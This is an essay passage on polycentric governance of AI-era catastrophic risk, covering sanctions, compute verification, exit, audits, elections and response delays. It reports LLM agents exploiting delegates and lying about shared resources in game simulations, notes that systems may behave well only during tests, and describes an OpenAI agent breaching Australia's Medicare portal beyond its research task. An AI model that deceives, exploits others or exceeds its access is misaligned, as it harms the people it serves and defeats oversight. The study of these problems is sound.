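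Penalties of this kind work if catastrophe requires several smaller breaches first. Suppose a laboratory would have to break four separate precautions before a pathogen could escape, and inspectors independently have an even chance of noticing each breach in time. The chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

With only one precaution, it is 0.5. So the rules should put as many detectable steps as possible between an ordinary lapse and a disaster. The scheme fails if a single insider can take every step in one night, or if an inspector overlooks all four breaches for the same reason.

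It is also less clear whom to penalize. A penalty could fine the owner or take away its vote, or it could narrow the AI system's permissions. One farmer's theft of water reveals little about other farmers, but if ten centers run copies of the same model, a serious violation by one copy is evidence against all ten. A mild warning to one center would leave most of the danger unaddressed, while suspending all ten at once would remove much of the protection. This choice would be less stark if the centers ran different systems.

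The penalties would also have to be enforced. In Maharashtra, India, researchers compared three forest communities whose rules all included graduated sanctions. Only one community applied the sanctions strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest well.

Conflict resolution probably transfers best. A company that disputes a fault notice could take it to a panel of three members with no stake in the case. The panel would have a deadline of a few days and access to an independent laboratory, and the process would not require new technology or a world court.

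The right to organize is harder to secure. A city or a company could take part in the watch only if its national government allowed it, and a security agency might order either one to withhold an alert. Elinor Ostrom observed that groups without official recognition have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity, because members who lose a vote can call in the authorities against the rest. States have no higher authority to call in, but an outvoted state can leave, which also pushes treaties toward unanimity.

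In a nested system, a hospital network could deal with a faulty sensor, a national agency with a dispute between two networks, and the international body only with what crosses a border. Some irrigators similarly use one set of rules to divide water among the main branches and another to divide it among the farmers on a branch. In their review, Cox and colleagues found weaker evidence for nesting than for any other principle. They also suggest broadening the principle to cover direct links between neighboring groups, which may serve the same purpose as a higher layer.

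### What AI could verify and what would stay hidden

Neighbors can monitor each other only if they can see what the others are doing. On steep slopes, where irrigated plots are small and close together, a farmer at the end of a canal can look uphill to see why the water has stopped. Much of what matters about an AI system can't be observed, by neighbors or anyone else.

Communities have sometimes regulated something easy to observe in place of what they cared about. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the common pasture in summer as that citizen could feed through the winter. The village could therefore limit grazing without measuring how much grass the cows ate. Ostrom explains that the rule was easy to check because the herdsmen already had to count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese.

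Computing power could be a similar substitute. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare chip sales, power use and satellite images with what each developer has declared. As with the cheese, some of the counting happens anyway, because cloud companies meter their customers' use to bill them.

AI could greatly reduce the work of this kind of checking, most of which is reading. A treaty might cover a million large computing jobs a year, ten of which break the rules. If an AI system flags 90 percent of the violations and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the lawful jobs, inspectors receive about 1,009 alerts, nine of them genuine. They have only about a thousandth of the jobs to examine, but fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and one violation is missed. Each alert may still require a visit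 that the host can delay or refuse, and AI does not help inspectors gain access.

Random checks can also save effort. A developer could hand over the records of a training run in many small segments, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspectors rerun m of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

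1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 1 percent of the segments in a training run are falsified, inspectors who rerun 300 segments chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, however long the run was. Inspectors could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished model's file when they test it, then check that the model a center later uses has the same fingerprint.

All of these methods depend on a declaration. The reruns do not reveal a training run that nobody declared, and the fingerprint does not show whether another model is running elsewhere. A state can hide a small data center more easily than a large one, and better training methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires. Once training is over, someone can carry a copy of the model away on a few storage drives, which satellites would not detect.

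Verifying how a system would behave is even harder. Inspectors can test a protective AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, but not in ones no one has imagined. A system that can tell a test from a real emergency might behave well only during tests. Even a simple claim about how a system is set up can be false. For example, a treaty declaration that the agents METR investigated were isolated from one another would have been wrong, perhaps without anyone lying.

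Using AI systems as inspectors is also difficult because a model that grades another model tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, as the research on correlated errors found. Evaders can use AI too, for instance to produce convincing false records. We don't yet know whether AI helps inspectors or evaders more, and no working AI treaty has inspections that could test this.

A treaty could therefore verify fairly well how many large computing facilities exist and roughly how much their owners use them. With some cooperation from developers, it could also verify declared training runs. It could hardly verify that no secret copies of a system exist, and it could not verify a system's intentions to a standard that worried military leaders would accept. The rules of a polycentric defense would therefore work best if they covered what inspectors can count, even where that is only a proxy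 for the dangers people fear.

### Whether the rules need a supreme enforcer

A critic can object that shared rules bind only if someone can force violators to obey. If such an enforcer exists, it is the real center of authority and the other centers are its subjects. Without one, the rules are only promises between rivals. Thomas Hobbes's argument about sovereignty leads to the same dilemma.

Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, traces economists' modern version of the argument to models in which each person decides alone, nobody communicates, and no authority enforces agreements. These models predict no cooperation if people interact only once. Many analysts therefore concluded that only an outside authority could solve such problems. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), Ostrom points out that much of this policy analysis assumes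 resource users care only about immediate gains and follow no norms.

In one-shot public goods experiments in many countries, participants contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group. In laboratory versions of the commons, people overharvested when they made decisions anonymously and could not talk, but not when they could talk face to face.

Elinor Ostrom's main reply to the objection, based on field cases, is that the users enforced the rules themselves. The guards in her successful cases were rarely outsiders. But monitoring is itself a public good, so each user should be tempted to leave it to others. She answers that monitoring also brings private benefits. In Törbel, the official who enforced the limit on cows kept half of the fines, and on a shared irrigation ditch, a farmer who stops someone from stealing water gets to use it.

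Törbel is only a partial answer to Hobbes. The villagers governed themselves within a canton and a federation that regarded their association as legitimate, and the acequias in New Mexico could take their disputes to court. The state did little of the daily enforcement, but its presence presumably discouraged people from settling pasture disputes by force. At the global level, no higher authority plays this role for the centers.

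International agreements are better evidence for that level. If a country loses a World Trade Organization case and doesn't comply, the organization may authorize the country that won to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The organization can't impose the penalty itself. Other agreements withhold benefits from countries that don't join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members in the chemicals it controls. In an AI agreement, the benefits might be advanced chips, cloud computing, early warnings and vaccines.

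Reciprocity has a condition that connects it to verification. Suppose two states each gain R a year when both keep an agreement and P a year when neither does, and a state gains T a year by cheating while the other complies. Each values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. If the victim discovers the cheating after k years and then stops cooperating for good, cheating does not pay as long as

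δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The threat is enough to deter cheating if the victim discovers it within six years (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but not if discovery takes seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Quick detection can therefore provide some of the deterrence that the critic expects from a supreme enforcer. But the formula applies only if the victim can still retaliate. If six years of secret AI development would give the cheater a decisive advantage, the victim could no longer punish it.

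Several centers can also enforce a rule together without any of them being supreme. Suppose that one could measure every center's power on a single scale. A violator has a share s of the total, and centers with a fraction r of the remaining power actually join in enforcing the rule. They are stronger than the violator if r(1 − s) > s, which means

s < r / (1 + r)

If all the other centers join forces, they can overpower any center that holds less than half of the total power. If only half of the remaining power joins, the limit falls to a third, and if only a quarter joins, it falls to a fifth. Real power can't simply be added up this way, since a small center may have a weapon that a large coalition cannot stop. But the calculation still counts against the claim that an enforcer must be more powerful than everyone else, because a coalition only has to be stronger than the violator it faces,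 and a different coalition can face the next one.

The weak point is whether r would be large enough. *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems* (Schoenefeld, 2023) notes that polycentric theory excludes coercion from the top by definition and relies on participants who are motivated to help with enforcement. It also points to research on other forms of governance suggesting that centers may need outside pressure before they pay attention to one another. Members that depend on the violator for chips or trade would have reasons not to help with enforcement. Cox and colleagues cite an argument by political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor that the successful commons worked because each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", in which everyone could be hurt by everyone else's refusal to cooperate.

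Technology could do some of the enforcing. Buterin's emergency brake for AI chips, for example, would not need a coalition to assemble after each violation. But whoever designs the chips and holds the keys would have some of the power that worries the critic.

None of these replies deals with the apocalyptic residual. The ordinary police of whichever center governs the place where such people are have to stop them. Other centers can penalize a center that fails to police its own territory, but this works only if that center still needs something from them. A center that can supply its own chips, energy and vaccines, and that holds nearly half of the total power, would follow the shared rules only as long as it chose to.

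## What keeps each center answerable to those it protects

Other centers can penalize a center that breaks the shared rules, but they may not notice or care if it mistreats only the people it protects. If those people can leave, they have their own remedy, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. But exit restrains a center only if the center loses something when people leave, and a large center may lose little when one person does.

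Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, whose simulations of AI-run centers came up earlier, calculated when the threat of exit is strong enough to deter abuse, then had language models play the game to test whether the threat worked.

### How large an accountable group can be

In the model, an agent can live on its own or join a group. One member of each group, the center, makes the decisions, and the others are its delegates. Every round, the group's m members, including the center, split a fixed fee κ equally. Each delegate also loses ℓ per round by giving up control. The center can exploit a delegate, which transfers d per round from that delegate to the center. Delegates can leave only once every L rounds, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. In the main example, κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5.

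A group has to be large enough to be worth joining. An agent on its own pays the whole fee, while a delegate pays a share of it and bears the loss of control. Joining is worthwhile if

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, which means m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

Here κ / (κ − ℓ) = 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. In a pair, the delegate's burden would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, more than the 1 it would bear alone. In a group of three, its burden is about 0.93.

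A group also has to be small enough for the center to miss a member who leaves. A center that exploits one delegate gains 0.4 in each of the five rounds before the delegate can go. Allowing for the chance that the game ends early, this is worth

d × (1 − δᴸ) / (1 − δ) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.99⁵) / 0.01 ≈ 1.96

The delegate then leaves with probability α, and the center's share of the fee rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The difference, κ/[m(m − 1)], is small, but the center pays it for the rest of the game. If the delegate is certain to leave (α = 1), the expected loss is

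[δᴸ / (1 − δ)] × κ / [m(m − 1)] ≈ 95.1 / [m(m − 1)]

In a group of seven, the center would lose 95.1/42 ≈ 2.26 through exploitation, more than the 1.96 it would gain. In a group of eight, it would lose only 95.1/56 ≈ 1.70, so exploitation would leave it better off. The largest accountable group therefore has seven members.

If 30 agents all want to belong to accountable groups of three to seven members, they need at least five centers (30/7, rounded up) and can have at most ten (30/3). A single group of 30 would be cheapest for everyone if its center behaved well, because each member would pay only a thirtieth of the fee. But that center would lose only 0.11 over the rest of the game if one member left, and it would gain eighteen times as much by exploiting a delegate.

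This argument for polycentric governance does not depend on local knowledge or on different tasks suiting different scales, but the calculation shows only which group sizes could work, not that agents will form such groups. The upper limit on group size also depends heavily on the details.

| Change to the main example | Largest accountable group |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Delegates can leave after every round | 16 |
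| Delegates can leave only every 20 rounds | 3 |
| Exploitation leads to departure half the time | 5 |
| Exploitation leads to departure a quarter of the time | 4 |
| The center gains 1 per round from each exploited delegate, not 0.4 | 4 |

Sometimes no group size is both large enough to make joining worthwhile and small enough to keep the center accountable. If giving up control lowered a delegate's payoff by 0.9 per round, a group would need ten members to be worth joining, but its center would be accountable only up to seven members. States that let a foreign AI system inspect their laboratories might well feel they had given up a lot of control.

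### What the language models did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used 30 agents in their simulations, all run by GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two models. Each run lasted 20 epochs of five rounds, and agents could change groups between epochs. Five runs began with one randomly chosen center in charge of everyone, and five matching runs began with every agent on its own and free to volunteer as a center. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize its own payoff. Delegates always noticed when their center exploited them, and they then had to leave it at the end of the epoch.

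The researchers counted an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members each, and 117 of the 200 epochs met this condition. The measure covers only group size. The groups competed under rules the researchers had fixed in advance, so the result does not show that AI agents can develop shared rules of their own.

| Outcome | One center at the start | No center at the start |
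|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of delegates' rounds in which the center exploited them, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centers' share of the gains from cooperation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 percent means the centers took more than cooperation had saved, leaving the delegates as a whole worse off than if they had lived alone. This happened in four of the five runs that started with a single center. When agents started on their own, delegates ended up slightly better off in every run.

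No arrangement lasted. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, lost the delegates their centers had exploited, and formed again around the same centers or new ones. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts no exploitation, Luna began exploiting someone in 21 percent of its decisions as a center, compared with 28 percent in larger groups.

Exit was weaker than the theory assumes because centers could replace the members they lost. The upper limit of seven applies only if nobody takes a departed delegate's place. In the simulations, other agents joined, and those who had left often got another chance to return. If a center with seven members refills an empty place after one epoch, then with the numbers in the main example it loses about 0.11 from the departure, after gaining 1.96 from the exploitation. The place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the loss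 outweighed the gain. New members also could not learn how a center had treated others, because only the center and the victim knew.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the same situations Luna had faced. Both models nearly always volunteered to become a center when they could (Luna in 97 percent of 4,551 cases, Sol in 99 percent). But in 1,988 decisions made once in charge, Sol began exploiting at least one more delegate 41.8 percent of the time, and Luna 31.8 percent.

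In 440 of these situations, Sol began exploiting someone and Luna did not. Luna's written explanations were mostly about the higher fees that would follow if members left, while Sol's were mostly about the new or returning members who would replace them. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its decision, but centers in the simulation did attract replacements, as Sol expected. A more capable center may therefore be harder to discipline, because it can better recognize when a penalty is weak.

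These results come from a simple game with few independent runs, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Sol's choices never affected what happened next, so nobody knows how a society of Sol agents would develop. A protective AI system would presumably be instructed to protect people, not to enrich itself, so the simulations cannot show how often one would abuse its position. They are more useful as a test of whether exit can restrain a profit-seeking center. In this game, a great deal of exploitation continued even though victims always noticed and always left. But both sets of runs allowed exit, so they do not show how much exit reduced exploitation.

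### Choosing an institution

Earlier experiments tested whether language models could govern themselves at all. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave five agents a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit. Together they could therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. Across this setting and two similar ones, GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. This fell to 33.3 percent when a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined an established community of GPT-4o agents. Those models are now old, but several later experiments use the same design.

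A year later, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose between two sets of rules. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without such sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common project. In the human experiment the researchers adapted, almost everyone had moved to the group with sanctions by the end.

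Some models did the same. Agents run by Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions 99.6 percent of the time and gave an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people did. Agents run by o1-mini, a model designed to reason at length before answering, chose it only 28 percent of the time and gave 5.4 tokens. One agent's stated reason was that without sanctions it could contribute nothing and keep more. Another reasoning model always chose the group with sanctions but gave only about 11 tokens. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

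The experiment points to a problem missing from the delegation model: people can leave a center to avoid doing their part as well as to escape abuse. If two disease-monitoring centers competed for members, a state with careless laboratories might choose the one with fewer inspections. Competition would then reward lax centers as well as honest ones, unless the shared rules set minimum standards that every center had to enforce.

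### When nobody can leave

A hospital can change the company that monitors its records, and a family can sometimes move to a country with a better health ministry, but nobody can move out of reach of a protector whose sensors and weapons cover the planet. In the delegation model, α is then zero, so no group of any size is accountable through exit.

Withdrawing from the agreement would do little to keep a center answerable. A state could leave the active shield, the proposed worldwide network of sensors and defensive machines, but the machines could still act on its territory. A state that left the disease watch would escape some duties but still benefit whenever the others stopped an outbreak. The remaining members might therefore see its departure as free riding, even if it left in protest.

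*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Four agents shared a pool worth $120, and whatever remained after each of 12 rounds doubled, up to the original amount. All four were equal in the basic game, but in the others one agent moved last, after seeing what the rest had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could take at most $30 a round like everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that remained. The design follows an experiment with 280 people, in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker found that this kind of power damages cooperation.

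Across eleven models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds 34.5 percent less often with a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent less often with a king, and 87.3 percent less often with a king who could also lie about the pool's size. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run among equals or with a boss, but in none with a king.

The subordinates in this game could not talk, punish the king or leave, and each model had only five runs per condition, so the results show what unchecked power did in a simple setting, not what a real protector would do. Some kings behaved well. With GPT-4o, the pool survived in all five runs when the king was honest, but in only three of five when the king could lie. The subordinates, however, could not ensure they got a good king. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round, when it no longer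 needed a healthy pool.

### Audits and courts

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention auditing, legal sanctions, reputation and collective exit as ways to keep larger centers accountable, but they do not model any of them. Their formula still helps show what each would have to do. In it, α is the probability that someone detects the abuse multiplied by the probability that someone then acts on it. An auditor can raise the probability of detection, but if auditors catch 90 percent of abuses and only one report in ten has consequences, α is 0.09.

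In a separate test by Borah, the model o4-mini recognized every false announcement about the size of the pool. Yet in the game itself, groups of o4-mini agents with a lying king lost the pool in every run, usually in the first round. The agents could detect the lie but had no way to act on it in the game.

Where people can still leave, publishing audit results could make exit a much stronger check on a center. If recruits could see how a center had treated its former members, fewer would join, and the vacancies it created would last longer. This would make the theory's assumption about replacements more realistic, though nobody has tested it in the delegation game. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite some related evidence from experiments with Chilean fishers, who frequently formed one coalition of everyone when monitoring was cheap, but many smaller ones when there was no monitoring.

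Where members cannot leave, an audit has to lead to some other penalty. In the main example, a center gains 1.96 by exploiting one delegate for five rounds. To deter this, a penalty at the end of those rounds would have to be about 2.06 if auditors always caught the abuse, and about 8.2 if they caught it one time in four. Unlike the threat of a single departure, this penalty does not weaken as the group grows. It could in principle restrain a center with a billion members, as long as it increased with the number of victims.

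Courts could impose such penalties and also limit what a center may do. The difference between Borah's boss and king suggests that limits matter a great deal, because both moved last and the boss differed only in having a cap. But the software enforced that cap, and a judge facing a center with its own weapons would have no such help. Before a dispute began, a court would need control over something the center cannot work without. For example, a monitoring system's permission to search medical records could expire every month unless the court renewed it.

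Anyone a center could harm, including people in countries that never joined, would also need the right to bring a case. Some evidence would have to stay secret because it described dangerous pathogens or gaps in the defenses. Judges and auditors would need access to it, but a center that decided who received clearance could keep out its most skeptical critics, so another body should grant the clearances.

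### Elections

People who cannot leave a center may still be able to replace whoever runs it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) added elections to the fishing game. Candidates with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans for the fishery, and the other agents elected a leader in each of up to six cycles. Across 640 simulations with three models, groups that held elections lasted 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4 percent more fish in total. They also lasted 35.5 percent longer than groups with a permanent leader.

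But groups with the best permanent leaders caught more than groups that held elections. With eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, the average total catch was 221 under a permanent leader who cared about both the group and itself, 179 with elections, and 101 under a permanent competitive leader, who usually exhausted the lake in the first cycle. The main value of elections was to protect groups from being stuck with a bad leader. A similar argument applies against relying on a single guardian, which might be excellent but which nobody could replace if it were not.

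Elections helped less when the candidates were mostly self-interested and the instructions allowed deception. Groups of GPT-4o agents then lasted an average of 1.8 cycles, about the same as without a leader. Only the leader saw the true catch figures, and the other agents had to rely on the leader's report. The leaders had little power to abuse, since each agent still decided how much to fish. The experiment does not show that a vote could remove a center that controlled weapons and refused to give up power.

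Voters would find it especially hard to judge how well a protector guards against rare catastrophes. Suppose one serious attack occurs each decade, and a careless protector misses one attack in ten. After ten years, it would still have a 90% chance of a perfect record. Voters would therefore also need evidence from audits and realistic tests.

A majority may also tolerate abuse of a minority. Suppose the center of a group of 30 in the delegation model exploits ten of its 29 delegates. It gains 4 per round, while each of the other 19 still loses only 0.63, compared with 1 if they lived alone. Those 19 are a majority and have good reason to keep the center. A protective AI system that watched everyone but detained only members of an unpopular group could likewise win every election. That minority would need courts, because it could neither leave nor outvote the rest.

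How a ballot describes a law can also affect whether it passes. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes simulations in which five agents shared a fishery and wrote their own laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and previewed its effects before the agents voted. Some laws removed a member from the group so that the fish would last longer for the others. These laws passed in 8 percent of votes when the preview named the member to be removed, but in 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis, so that the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap.

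If people react in the same way, a center could gain dangerous powers by asking for them in advance. Voters who would never agree to let a protector cut off a particular city might let it isolate "any area that poses an extreme threat". As a safeguard, such powers could expire soon after each use and require a new vote that names the people affected.

Rehm also tested whether self-government helped simulated groups survive. With plenty of fish, 75 percent of groups that could make laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups that could not, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for everyone, self-government made almost no difference, with 2.5 percent of groups succeeding with it and none without it. Letting one agent make laws without a vote raised the success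 rate to 15 percent, which was not a statistically clear improvement either. Giving the group a reserve of resources raised it more, to 27.5 percent.

### Withdrawing what a center needs

Delegates have little influence over a large center individually but a lot together. If all 29 delegates of a 30-member group left for good, the center would lose about 92 over the rest of the game. It gains 1.96 by exploiting one of them for an epoch, and 57 by exploiting all of them. The center would therefore be deterred if it believed that everyone would leave once it exploited anyone. With these numbers, a promise to do so works in groups of up to 48 members, compared with seven when only the victim leaves. In a larger group, the center would gain more by exploiting all its delegates for one epoch than it would lose when they left.

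It is hard to get the delegates to keep that promise. Those whom the center treats well would each lose about 0.37 per round by leaving to live alone, so they would rather stay and let the victims leave by themselves. If they could all move to another center together, they would lose almost nothing. Having other centers to move to therefore makes it easier for people to stand up for each other, even if most never need to move.

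People cannot leave a planet-wide protector in this way, but governments and companies could stop supplying it with money, chips, electricity, data or staff. They would need to choose carefully what to withhold. If members of the disease watch stopped sharing clinic data to protest against an abusive center, an outbreak could kill their own citizens, and a center that knew this might not take the threat seriously. Members could instead pay their fees into a blocked account, which would hurt the people who run the center before it weakened the protection.

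A better option is to have another center ready to take over. If a second laboratory network can verify outbreaks, the members can take that task away from the international health body without anyone having to relocate or lose protection. The overlap between centers that guards against accidental failure would also let members dismiss a center for misconduct.

The delegation model suggests two conditions for this to work. Members should be able to move the task often, because the largest accountable group shrinks from 16 to 3 when members can leave only every 20 rounds instead of every round. It should also be hard for the dismissed center to get the task back, or it will treat dismissal as a brief interruption, much as Sol expected departing members to return. The rules could bar the center from the task for several years and require an independent inspection before it resumed.

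A replacement that exists only on paper, or that depends on the first center for its data, would also leave the members without a working alternative. Keeping a second network trained and equipped costs money every year, and governments may be tempted to cut it because the first one has performed well.

Withdrawal could work quite well for a center that only detects or verifies outbreaks, since such a center cannot force anyone to keep using it. Withdrawal is much less promising for the active shield. If a part of the shield could produce or seize energy and spare parts, the other parts would have to be strong enough to shut it down.

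## Acting in time without a commander

Audits, courts and replacement centers all take time, and a fast outbreak may not leave much. A commander could skip many of the discussions that a polycentric order depends on. How much that would help depends on what delays the response after the first sign of trouble.

### An alarm in the disease watch

Suppose a company's AI system in the hypothetical disease watch finds the same unusual illness at clinics in two cities. The company spends two days ruling out a software fault. It pays for this work itself, and a false alarm would embarrass it, so it is tempted to keep checking until it is certain.

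Another day passes before someone at every other center has read the company's alert. To avoid this wait, each member would have to pay for round-the-clock staff, mostly to read alerts that turn out not to matter.

The international health body then needs three days to obtain samples and have independent laboratories test them. Some of this time goes to testing and the rest to negotiation, because a hospital or government may want to settle who can use its samples before handing them over.

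Finally, the health ministries take four days to decide what to do. Each would pay for its own precautions while its neighbors shared the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. They may also argue about who pays for countermeasures and who gets the first supplies. Then they have to agree on what to tell the public, since people may ignore advice that differs from one country to the next.

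These durations are invented. They add up to ten days, and if cases double every three days, there will be about ten times as many by then (2^(10/3) ≈ 10). A commander could order the hospital to release its samples and could cut most of the bargaining between ministries, but would still have to notice the illness, rule out a fault and wait for the tests.

### The Medicare portal

A recent case in Australia gives real figures for several of these delays. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

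| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | Up to 55 days | Nobody had noticed the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told the government |
| September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | OpenAI had emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, but nobody there had read the message |
| September 11 to 15 | 4 days | The agency was checking whether the security flaw was real |
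| September 15 to 19 | 4 days | The agency had confirmed the flaw, but the prime minister's office did not yet know |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 days | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

The centers spent hardly any of this time bargaining with each other. For most of the first 84 days, nobody knew about the breach, so a commander could not have responded either. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed the records of its past tests. The company attributed its delay after that to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia then spent four days, including a weekend, on its own checks. If OpenAI had sent a preliminary warning in August, both could have investigated at the same time, and the agency could have closed a gap that others might also have found.

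The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that even after staff read the email, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

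OpenAI was the source of the problem and, for at least four weeks, the only party that knew about it. A center in that position has an obvious reason to delay, though the released documents do not establish that OpenAI delayed for that reason. In October its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced new measures (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

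The breach did little damage. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. People might have responded faster if lives had been at stake, but they would first have had to recognize the danger.

### The lost month of COVID-19

In the early weeks of COVID-19, the need for agreement caused some of the delay. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency on the advice of an expert committee, but it cannot order governments to respond. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reviewed how this worked in practice.

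Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* says the panel concluded that the outbreak in Wuhan probably met the criteria for an emergency when the committee first met on January 22, 2020. The committee was divided, and the declaration came only on January 30. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, according to Hot Air's *The lost month that haunts the world* (2021). At the doubling time assumed for the disease watch, cases would grow about sixfold in eight days.

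Many countries took only minimal action after the declaration, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021). Tandon reports in India's *Tribune* that the panel called February "a lost month" and found that most governments took serious action only once their case numbers had risen sharply. They were free to act throughout this time. An earlier declaration would therefore have helped only if governments had taken it more seriously than the one they got.

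This is better evidence for a commander than the Medicare case, because someone with authority over governments could have ordered testing and isolation in early February. But in January a commander would have had the same uncertain information that divided the committee, and a wrong order would have applied everywhere. The panel also judged the committee in hindsight.

One of the panel's criticisms points to a different remedy. Before scientists had confirmed that the virus spread between people, the WHO could have advised countries to assume that it did. Such advice would have required much less certainty than an emergency declaration, and the WHO could have withdrawn it later.

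### Two opposite errors

Letting every center act as soon as it sees fit would avoid the delays of agreement, but it would bring back the unilateralist's curse, the danger that arose earlier when any of 20 laboratories could run a ruinous experiment. Suppose that scientists have developed a vaccine that spreads from person to person by itself. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Five centers are each able to release it, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it should. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

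1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analyze the curse in general form in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each agent wants to act only if doing so would benefit everyone, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, and the agent with that estimate acts. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent then acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time, while at least one member of a group of four does so about half the time.

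The opposite rule would let the centers act only if all of them consent. If an action is needed and each of the five has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. In an emergency, late consent can do as much harm as a refusal.

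A single commander with the same judgment as any one center would make each error only 10 percent of the time. On these numbers, a commander does better than either rule, but so does any arrangement that names one decider for each action in advance. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest member of the group decides. In their model, this removes the group's bias toward acting, but not the tallest member's own mistakes. A polycentric order could name a different center for each kind of decision and get much of the benefit of a commander without having one center decide everything.

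The 41 percent figure also depends on the centers making mistakes independently. If all five used the same AI model and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 10 percent, but no center could warn the others.

When no one has been chosen to decide, a center can guard against the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would believe if every other center had considered the same question and declined to act. Bostrom and colleagues find, in one version of their model, that agents should become considerably more cautious even in a group of two, and more so in a group of four. To use this method, each center must know roughly how many others could act.

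One objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have opposed it. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues from such history that the curse is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that successes may be easier to remember than failures, such as the release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. They add that lone action may have done good in the past because other pressures to conform were too strong.

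Ellsberg's case supports a narrower conclusion for the disease watch, because he released information and left others to decide what to do about it. An overruled center should likewise remain free to warn everyone, even if it is not allowed to release a vaccine.

### Who may do what

The rules could therefore let any center take steps it can easily undo, and reserve all other steps for a center the members have named beforehand. In the disease watch, the rules might work like this.

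| Action | If it turns out to be a mistake | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn all members | They lose some time | Any center |
| Pause laboratory work or an AI system | Work resumes | Any center, for its own facilities |
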